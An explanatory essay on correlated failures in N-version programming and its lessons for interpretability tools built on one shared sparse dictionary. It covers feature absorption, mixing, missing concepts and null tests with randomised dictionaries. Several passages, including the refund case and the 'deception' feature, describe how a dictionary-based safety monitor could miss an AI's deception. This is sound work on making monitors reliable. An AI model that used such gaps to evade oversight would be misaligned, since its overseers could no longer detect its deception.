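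The critics also complained that the classroom process was casual and that there were too few acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing first, and that the 200 acceptance tests served only to admit programs to the experiment. The resulting programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson concede that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

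Another objection was that the launch problem was too small. Its specification was six pages long and some of the programs were only a few hundred lines, whereas the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages. According to Knight and Leveson, both problems were small by industrial standards, and the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. Those requirements left the programmers less room to differ.

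Joseph argued that two wrong programs mislead a voter only if they give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the voter can at least detect an error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when it is needed has also failed. They also reported that a new count, with a separate vote on each of the 241 results, matched the original.

The critics were right that a student exercise cannot show how strongly the failures of professional programs are correlated, but they had no data showing independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a larger experiment, in which sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. Kelly was one of the researchers, and the development method was close to UCLA's. According to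 Knight and Leveson, these programs didn't fail independently either.

### What voting still gained

Knight and Leveson found that N-version programming still reduced failures. When they formed triples from their 27 programs and took majority votes, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

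In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 language models, working through five coding tools, and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

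The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, the smallest circle is a smaller one whose diameter is the triangle's longest side. Using a different coding tool or programming language helped little. Among pairs of programs from different tools in which both had failed at least once, more than half of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, but if failures had been independent, the expected average would have been below one.

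| Experiment | Versions | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 17 times |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30 times, or 4 times according to Bishop |
| Flight controller described by Bishop | 12 | not given | not given | 13 to 58 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | about 3 times |

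The two figures for the NASA experiment of Eckhardt and colleagues are hard to reconcile. The larger one follows from the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply, while Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate. Both are averages that hide a lot of variation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that some of Knight and Leveson's triples were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. An average gain is therefore weak evidence that a particular set of three programs is safe, and a good record for agreement between interpretability tools would likewise reveal little about one particular feature.

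### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if the programmers have no influence on each other at all. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Now choose two programmers and one input X at random. The probability that the first program fails is the average difficulty:

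P(one fails) = E[θ(X)]

On any given input x, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So

P(both fail) = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The squared average is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance adds to that rate, and it is positive unless practically every input is equally hard. Programs written with no contact between programmers should therefore fail together more often than independence predicts.

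Suppose each program fails 10% of the time on a tenth of the inputs and never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.01² = 0.0001. The actual joint rate is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times higher. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the probability that the second program fails rises from 1% to 10%.

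An input can be hard without confusing people. Bishop describes a mechanism called *error masking*. Suppose the output is true if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in computing one condition then changes the output only if all the others are false. If the others are all false on a proportion P₀ of inputs, and two programs have unrelated internal errors at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀. They fail together at the rate abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times what independence predicts. With P₀ = 0.1, this is again a factor of ten.

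The launch problem has many steps of this kind, so Bishop suggests it could be close to a worst case. This is probably a better reason for caution about Knight and Leveson's numbers than most of those their critics gave. But it doesn't justify assuming that versions fail independently, because the NASA program offered little scope for error masking and its versions still failed together.

Variation in difficulty can also increase the number of programs a system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails with probability 0.0002, and the system must fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough, but under their model the system needs seventeen.

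For some inputs, adding programs makes failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a single program fails on it with probability 0.6, but a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.648. As more programs are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on that input. The proportion of inputs that most programmers get wrong therefore sets a floor on the system's failure rate, much as a shared error sets a ceiling on the likelihood ratio from agreeing tools.

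### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two programmers come from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

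P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] · E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

In the example, suppose that methods A and B each fail 10% of the time on a tenth of the inputs. If these are the same inputs, the joint failure rate is still 0.001. If only half are the same, it falls to 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. If none are the same, the methods never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Bishop reports a real case of this in an experiment with reactor software. Two programs computed the same true-or-false value. A fault in one could only produce a wrong "true" and a fault in the other could only produce a wrong "false", so at least one of them had to be right on any given input.

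Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a different method may be worse. Pairing a good program with a much less reliable one can produce more joint failures than pairing two good programs, even if the good ones have more similar weaknesses.

For interpretability, this suggests choosing a second check that can succeed where the first is likely to fail, for example in telling deception from reassurance.

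### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often use a simpler model for redundant equipment such as pumps or valves. The *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables all the components at once, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. The rest are independent. If each component fails with probability p when needed, the probability that two fail together is approximately

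P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.009² = 0.000081, for a total of about 0.00108. Full independence would give 0.0001. A third component reduces the independent part to less than one in a million, but the common part remains at 0.001. Buying more components of the same kind would then bring almost no benefit, and the money would be better spent on reducing β.

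The refund example fits this model with p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, because the dictionary caused half of each tool's false yeses.

The beta-factor model attributes all joint failures beyond those expected by chance to a common cause, whereas Eckhardt and Lee's model attributes them to variation in difficulty. The two explanations are related. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the reasoning about difficulty to hardware, explaining common-mode failures by variation in a component's failure probability across operating environments. Both models require a number estimated from data. Engineers can estimate β from the failure records of similar equipment, but there is no comparable record for dictionaries.

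### How far the analogy goes

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared a specification, but each wrote a separate program. The closest thing they had to a shared dictionary was a function for comparing real numbers, which Knight and Leveson supplied and told all the students to use. An error in that function could have affected all 27 programs, no matter how independently the students worked. An error in a shared dictionary could likewise affect feature inspection, attribution graphs and steering, which depend on the dictionary far more than the programs depended on the comparison function.

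This makes the dependence stronger than in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Two programmers who face the same hard input each have their own chance of getting it right, which is why the model squares θ(x). If both programs call the same faulty function, an error in that function reaches both. In the example above, running one program twice gives a joint failure rate of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for two separately written programs and 0.0001 under independence. The three interpretability tools have less strongly correlated errors than one program run three times, because each adds steps of its own and steering also depends on the model's later layers. A retrained dictionary would be closer to a second version because it would have its own encoder and decoder vectors, although it can share training data and an objective with the first, as the students shared a specification.

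The calculations about joint failure carry over to the three tools, but those about majority votes don't. A voter can compare the outputs of N-version programs directly because the programs all perform the same task. The three tools measure different things, so two positive results cannot outvote a negative one. If the feature has a good label and a strong path in the graph but steering has no effect, the researcher has to find out why.

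Joseph's objection about different wrong answers is useful here. When the only possible answers are yes and no, any two wrong answers to the same question must agree. "Does this feature represent deception?" is such a question, so mistaken tools can easily agree on it. They are less likely to agree by mistake on a more specific answer, such as "Sacramento" in the test by Hanna and colleagues.

The most serious difference is that interpretability has no gold program. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a trusted answer for every input. If they had only compared the 27 programs with each other, any input on which all of them made the same mistake would have looked like a success. Researchers who use a dictionary usually have no independent record of what the model represents. They can get closer to a gold program by damaging a dictionary on purpose, because they then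 know part of it is wrong and can check whether the tools still agree.

Knight and Leveson also drew a lesson from hardware designers, who work out which faults could disable several redundant parts at once, then change the design to remove those faults or make them less likely. They don't rely on chance to make the parts fail separately. For a shared dictionary, this means tracing each kind of error through the encoder, the decoder and the label to see which of the three tools could give wrong results because of it.

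## Which errors in a dictionary reach all three tools?

A dictionary can misdescribe a model in several known ways. Some of these errors produce the same false reading in feature inspection, attribution graphs and steering. Others would make the tools' results conflict, but often only if the researcher runs a further comparison.

### A concept with no feature

Suppose the model in the refund case represents that no refund exists, but the dictionary has no feature for this. The information is then in the reconstruction residual. Feature inspection misses it because it covers only the features in the dictionary. The attribution graph includes its influence, but only inside unlabelled error nodes. Steering moves the model along decoder directions and leaves the residual unchanged. Since none of the tools identifies the information, the researchers might conclude that the model did not know the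 refund was missing.

That conclusion would rest on weak evidence. Suppose the dictionary lacks features for 30% of the concepts the model uses. If the model uses a concept, all three tools then miss it with probability at least 0.3. By the reasoning that gave the ceiling of 1/q, the failure of all three tools to find the concept can multiply the odds that the model doesn't use it by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

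Training can leave out a concept that matters a great deal to the model, because the loss does not depend on how later layers use it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error does not directly measure whether a concept can still be read from the reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. If decoder directions have length 1 and the penalty is 2λ per unit of activation, an extra feature cannot lower the loss once every residual is at most λ long. A concept that moves the activation by less than λ could therefore stay in the residual however large the dictionary becomes.

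A small part of an activation can have most of the effect on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into two parts, one aligned with directions that strongly affect the output and one containing the remainder. The aligned part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with the matching part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The experiment did not test what any particular dictionary misses, but it shows that a dictionary could explain most of the variance and still miss the part that most affects the output.

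More direct measurements also suggest that the residual matters. For the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error nodes, which represent the residual. That share is well above the transcoder's reconstruction error, although the two figures measure different things. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, the share was 63%.

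In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed the residual while studying how Pythia-70M, a small open model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their SAEs left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained. Removing the residuals of the SAEs on the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The model also lost the ability to do the task when they disabled just a few features and left every residual in place. The features were therefore necessary for this task but not enough on their own. Some of the damage from removing residuals may have come from feeding later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, so the result does not prove that the residual contained missing concepts about grammar.

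A wider dictionary may not help much. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues could predict 70 to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length with a linear function of the activation. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The omissions are therefore systematic, so two dictionaries of different sizes could easily miss the same thing.

Standard interventions, such as those in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), hold the residual fixed, so they do not test it either. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that changing a feature also changes the residual at a later SAE, and that this change in the residual offsets part of the change in the features there. Predictions from the graph omit this effect. The test covered one pair of SAEs and one grammatical task.

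Large error nodes are at least a sign that something is missing, though they don't show what. A researcher who suspects that a particular concept is missing can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect the concept directly from activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful intent in user prompts better than SAEs did. If a probe detects a concept that no feature does, the dictionary may lack that concept, although the model doesn't necessarily use it.

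### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

A dictionary's feature for a concept can also fail to activate on some of the concept's clearest examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. On those examples, a more specific feature activates and represents the general concept too, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction u and "elephant" by a direction v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every elephant is an animal, so a token about an elephant has the activation u + v. Of all tokens, 5% are about elephants, 20% are about other animals and 75% are not about animals.

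The obvious dictionary has an "animal" feature with encoder and decoder u, and an "elephant" feature with encoder and decoder v. Both are active on elephants. An absorbing dictionary changes the "animal" encoder to u − v and the "elephant" decoder to u + v. On an elephant, the "animal" feature's activation is now

(u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0

and the "elephant" feature writes u + v by itself. On a dog, the "animal" feature still has activation 1 and writes u. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing one needs less total activation.

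| Subject of the token | Probability | Activation vector | Total feature activation, separate | Total feature activation, absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another animal | 0.20 | u | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant | 0.05 | u + v | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The penalty in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues also depends on the length of the decoder direction, which is √2 for u + v. This narrows the difference, but the absorbing dictionary still has a lower average penalty, 0.27 against 0.30 for the separate features. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty. If the "animal" encoder is u − δv and the "elephant" decoder is v + δu, the penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, so training can move gradually from the separate features to the absorbing ones while lowering the penalty throughout.

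This comparison covers only one family of dictionaries, and some other solution might be better still. Dorrell's more general result is that in an optimal dictionary, no feature can be active only when another is, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Separate "animal" and "elephant" features break this rule. Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on artificial data with four features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5%. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one of the rarer features could occur only alongside the common one.

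Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. One SAE feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Disabling it badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, disabling the feature no longer had a significant effect.

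Absorption is hard to notice with the usual tools. The texts that most strongly activate the "animal" feature are about dogs and horses, as its label suggests, so a researcher can't tell from them that elephants are missing. On a prompt about an elephant, the attribution graph has no "animal" node. Setting the "animal" feature to zero has no effect, because it is already at zero. The researcher now has three reasons, apparently consistent but all wrong, to think that the model answers without using the concept of an animal.

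Steering the "elephant" feature could reveal the mistake. Turning it down subtracts u + v, so the model should lose the information that the subject is an animal as well as that it is an elephant, which is a wider effect than the label implies. A researcher could also run the "animal" encoder over a list of animals and look for any that fail to activate it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder might be another clue, though it can have other causes. In the example, each feature's encoder-decoder cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71.

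How often all this happens is less clear. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rates reached about 35%. The rates rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. But the tests on language models covered only first letters, and the measure depends on thresholds chosen by hand. It could also miss cases where several features share the absorbed concept.

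Real models may not fit the simple account in which a child feature absorbs its parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that none of the features it checked for absorbing first-letter information was a true subset of the general feature. The two overlapped, and the SAE used the more specific one on the shared tokens. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature missed, so the gaps were spread widely. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that absorption does not appear in their transcoders by default. Absorption is well established for SAEs, but its rate in any particular transcoder is an open question.

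Such gaps would badly affect a safety monitor. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where a feature should be active every time. If a "false statements about money" feature had absorbed part of a "deception" feature, the deception feature could be inactive in the conversations a company most wanted to check.

### One concept in many features

In *feature splitting*, a dictionary represents one broad concept with several narrower features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may be split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. No feature then represents punctuation in general, even if the model uses that general concept.

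Feature splitting can be harmless. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. The two are easy to recognize as related, and a classifier that used both detected the letter much better than one that used either alone.

But the training objective can reward splits that correspond to nothing in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a simple two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the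 sets had little overlap.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can have a separate feature for every data point if it is large enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs add concepts that smaller ones lacked, but may also learn narrower compound concepts to improve sparsity. The narrowness of a label therefore depends partly on the dictionary size that researchers chose.

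Suppose a model uses a general punctuation signal to start a new clause, but the dictionary has only a separate feature for each punctuation mark. On a prompt with a comma, inspection gives the label "comma", the graph has a path from "comma" to the output, and turning the feature down changes the output. All three results suggest a rule about commas that the model doesn't have. The researcher would need to compare prompts with other punctuation marks. If the features for those marks have nearly the same effect, the separate labels are probably too narrow.

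### Several concepts in one feature

The opposite error is *mixing*, in which one feature combines several concepts. Shi and colleagues report that narrow dictionaries tend to merge correlated concepts because this reduces reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty can also favour merging, and Zhang (2026) calculates in *HiPACE* when it does so for a family of related concepts, such as several kinds of fruit.

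Suppose k of these concepts are active together and each contributes its own component of length α in addition to a shared direction. With a penalty of λ for each active feature, k separate features cost λk and leave no error. A single shared feature costs only λ, but it misses the k individual components, which adds an error of α²k. The shared feature is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 1, the threshold is 2 with two active concepts and 1.25 with five, so merging becomes favorable at a lower penalty when more concepts in the family are active. In SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160m, the gaps between general and specific decoder directions largely followed the order this theory predicts.

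Mixing is probably the most dangerous of these errors in the refund case, because the tools give convincing positive results. In this example, the first coordinate of the residual stream stands for deception and the second for reassurance. The dictionary's training text contained many swindlers who reassure their victims, so the dictionary learned one feature for both concepts, with decoder direction (0.7, 0.7). The texts that activate this feature most strongly contain both concepts, but the researcher labels it "deception".

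Now suppose the later feature "say 'processed'" responds only to reassurance, so its encoder direction is (0, 1). If the mixed feature has activation 3, the edge between them is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Turning the mixed feature off must lower the later feature's pre-activation by the same amount. The graph and steering therefore both give 2.1 as the contribution of "deception", although deception contributed nothing.

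A conflict appears only when one concept occurs without the other, as in truthful replies about refunds, where the mixed feature should still be active. The researcher could also increase the feature's activation on neutral prompts and see whether the model starts to lie or just becomes comforting. But Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge the two concepts, in which case the error would be in the label rather than the dictionary.

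### The right output by another mechanism

An SAE can only misdescribe what an activation contains, but a transcoder can also misdescribe how the model computes it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values. For each input coordinate xᵢ, the layer's output is

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is positive, the left-hand term equals xᵢ and the right-hand term is zero. If xᵢ is negative, the right-hand term equals its absolute value. The layer treats each coordinate separately, so the true mechanism has two features per coordinate. Each coordinate in the training data is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly those features.

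Olah then made one input much more common. The point p has a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a new feature that contributes

p · ReLU(s(p · x) − b)

with a scale s and an offset b. If s = 1 and b = 2, for example, this feature has activation 3 − 2 = 1 on p, and so it writes the correct output, p. It is silent on an input where just one of the three coordinates is 1. The ordinary features for those coordinates also changed direction so that they were no longer active on p. The transcoder had memorised p, while the layer it was supposed to describe has no special treatment for p at all.

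A transcoder learns a memorising feature only if its training data repeats an input and its training penalises active features. On a repeated input p, the true mechanism needs three active features, whereas the memorising feature can replace all three. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active feature adds λ to the loss, memorising p lowers the average penalty by 2λr. This is consistent with Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether such features form.

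All three tools could make this look like memorisation by the model. The feature's strongest examples are copies of p, so inspection gives it a very clear label. In a graph for p, a single node leads to all three outputs. Turning the feature off subtracts p from the layer's output and removes all three values, as the graph predicts. Language models probably memorise some texts, such as a common copyright notice, so the researcher would have little reason to suspect an error.

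The two mechanisms respond differently when the input changes. Suppose the first coordinate drops from 1 to 0.9. The real layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1) in its first three coordinates. The memorising feature has activation 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so if the ordinary features stay off, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Steering an earlier feature that affects only the first coordinate would therefore contradict the graph, even though steering the memorising feature would confirm it.

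### Jacobian matching

The layer's Jacobian, here the effect of each input on each output, shows the same difference. Around p, each of the layer's first three outputs depends only on the corresponding input, so this three-by-three block has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the memorising feature, every entry in the block is 1, because each input affects all three outputs.

Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, adds a penalty for this difference to the transcoder's training loss:

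‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 in the example. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a huge amount of computation. Multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, with much less computation. Adding the penalty removed the memorising feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

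Matching the Jacobian has its own problems. A transcoder could learn features with large weights but very negative offsets, which change the Jacobian a lot while being barely active. A penalty closer to a count of active features discourages this. Superposition is a deeper problem. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian includes small effects from those other things. Olah expects a good transcoder to leave these effects out, so a perfect match may not be desirable. The study is an informal note on a toy problem, and Olah asks readers to treat it as preliminary.

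In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, where 1 would mean identical up to scale. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched single neurons in the MLP. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. This is worrying for graphs built from those remaining features. However, superposition should lower the score even for a faithful transcoder, and the researchers did not test whether the features gave wrong predictions under intervention.

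Transcoders can also be expected to stay fairly close to the truth, because each one has to predict a layer's output using a single nonlinear step, which leaves less room for an alternative method than imitating the whole model would. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained both kinds of dictionary on a model whose MLP features are known by construction. Transcoders beat SAEs on every measure in every configuration, probably in part because a transcoder has to learn which inputs activate each feature as well as what the feature writes, whereas an SAE needs only a sparse description of the output. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom and can skip intermediate steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in another toy model.

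### Error by tool

The table shows how each error affects the three tools in normal use on one prompt. "E" marks an entry supported by experiments, sometimes only on a toy model, and "R" marks one based on reasoning about how the tools work. In every row, the tools' usual results can agree on something false. Error nodes are the only warning that appears without a further test. The last column lists comparisons that would reveal other conflicts.

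| Error | Feature inspection | Attribution graph | Steering | False agreement | Visible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | No feature to inspect (R) | Influence passes through error nodes (E) | No direction to change (R) | The model does not use the concept (R) | Large error nodes (E); a probe finds the concept (R) |
| Absorption | Label fits the strongest examples, gaps stay hidden (E) | General feature is absent (R) | Turning down the general feature does nothing (R) | The general concept plays no part here (R) | Turning down the specific feature removes the general concept too (E) |
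| Splitting | Narrow, accurate-looking labels (E) | Path from one narrow feature (R) | Narrow feature changes the output (R) | The model uses a narrow rule (R) | Sibling features have the same effect on other prompts (R) |
| Mixing | Label names one of several concepts (R) | Path may depend on another of them (R) | Output changes because of that other concept (R) | The named concept caused the output (R) | Feature is active where the named concept is absent (R) |
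| Another mechanism | Clean label for a repeated input (E) | One path replaces several (R) | Changing the feature has the predicted effect (R) | The model memorised the input (R) | Jacobians differ (E); changing earlier inputs contradicts the graph (R) |

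## Do the checks still pass when the dictionary is partly random?

Researchers seldom know which parts of a dictionary are wrong, but they can build one with parts they know are wrong. They choose the decoder directions at random and keep them fixed during training, so the directions contain nothing learned from the model. Running the usual checks on this dictionary is called a *null test*. If it passes as often as an ordinary dictionary, passing is only weak evidence that a dictionary is good, because a check is informative only when a bad dictionary is less likely to pass it than a good one.

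Suppose 80% of the features in a trained dictionary pass a set of checks. If 70% of the features in a partly random dictionary also pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, so a pass would raise the probability that a feature came from the trained dictionary from 50% to 53%. If only 10% pass, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 89%. Equal pass rates would mean that these checks can't distinguish the two dictionaries, though one could still be better than the other.

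### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They generated activations from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and trained four SAE designs on them. These were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which trains a series of nested dictionaries.

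When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the 3,200 true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered more. The first three still explained about 71% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that this gap between recovery and reconstruction is expected in theory, since many different sparse dictionaries can reconstruct the same data well.

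The researchers' artificial features were active independently, unlike concepts in real text, so they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. They measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned one. With 20 features active at a time, TopK reached 0.64 and the other designs reached 0.31 to 0.44, although every design explained at least 77% of the variance.

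Recovery depends heavily on the set-up. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on data from the same source and found average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79. This measure covers only as many true features as the dictionary has room for. The 9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of a language model's dictionary is right, but it does show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

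### Three partly random dictionaries

No list of true features exists for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

- In the *frozen-decoder* version, every feature writes a fixed random direction and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the *soft-frozen-decoder* version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
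- In the *frozen-encoder* version, random directions determine when features are active, and training adjusts what they write.

The researchers scored each dictionary in three ways. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 features from the passages that activated it most strongly. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature, half of which did. For *sparse probing*, the researchers picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept from other text, then measured how accurately it classified new examples. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both of these tests.

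The *causal editing* score comes from the RAVEL benchmark. For example, a successful edit to the activations for "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others.

The paper's abstract reports that the partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The main text gives the interpretability score as 0.88 instead of 0.87. The table gives the other scores for these BatchTopK dictionaries, all from layer 12 of Gemma with about 160 active features per token.

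| Dictionary | What training can change | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Encoder and decoder | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and decoder within limits | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No partly random dictionary matches the fully trained one in every column. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing and nearly matches it on labels, but loses over a quarter of the trained dictionary's margin over guessing in the probing test. The frozen decoder keeps most of that margin, but its editing score is about 23% lower than the trained dictionary's. In this row, the frozen decoder's random directions still depend partly on the model, because the researchers drew them to vary in the same way as real activations.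 When they drew directions evenly from all possible ones instead, its probing score was 0.67.

Across the models, layers and designs in the detailed comparison, full training did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on single-feature probing. It always explained significantly more variance. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the versions are equal. "Match" is too strong a word for the overall result. But the differences are often small, and a researcher who saw only a soft-frozen dictionary's scores would have little reason to distrust it.

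### Checks that use only the encoder

In a null test, a check can detect the random part of a dictionary only if it uses that part. Labeling and probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A dictionary with a random decoder and a learned encoder is therefore a weak test of both, because the encoder must still learn something about the activations to reconstruct them from random directions.

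Chanin separated the two halves more cleanly with an existing SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one copy, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features, so each feature was active on the same texts as before but wrote another feature's direction. A second copy was completely random, with a threshold that kept the number of active features about the same.

| Dictionary | Label score | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
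|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Decoder directions shuffled | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Wholly random | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Shuffling left the label and probing scores unchanged, but the editing score collapsed. This is reassuring for the three interpretability tools in one respect, because it suggests that errors confined to the decoder are less likely to make inspection and steering agree on something false. If the "deception" feature in the refund case had the right encoder but another feature's decoder direction, inspection would miss the error, but an intervention would have a good chance of revealing it.

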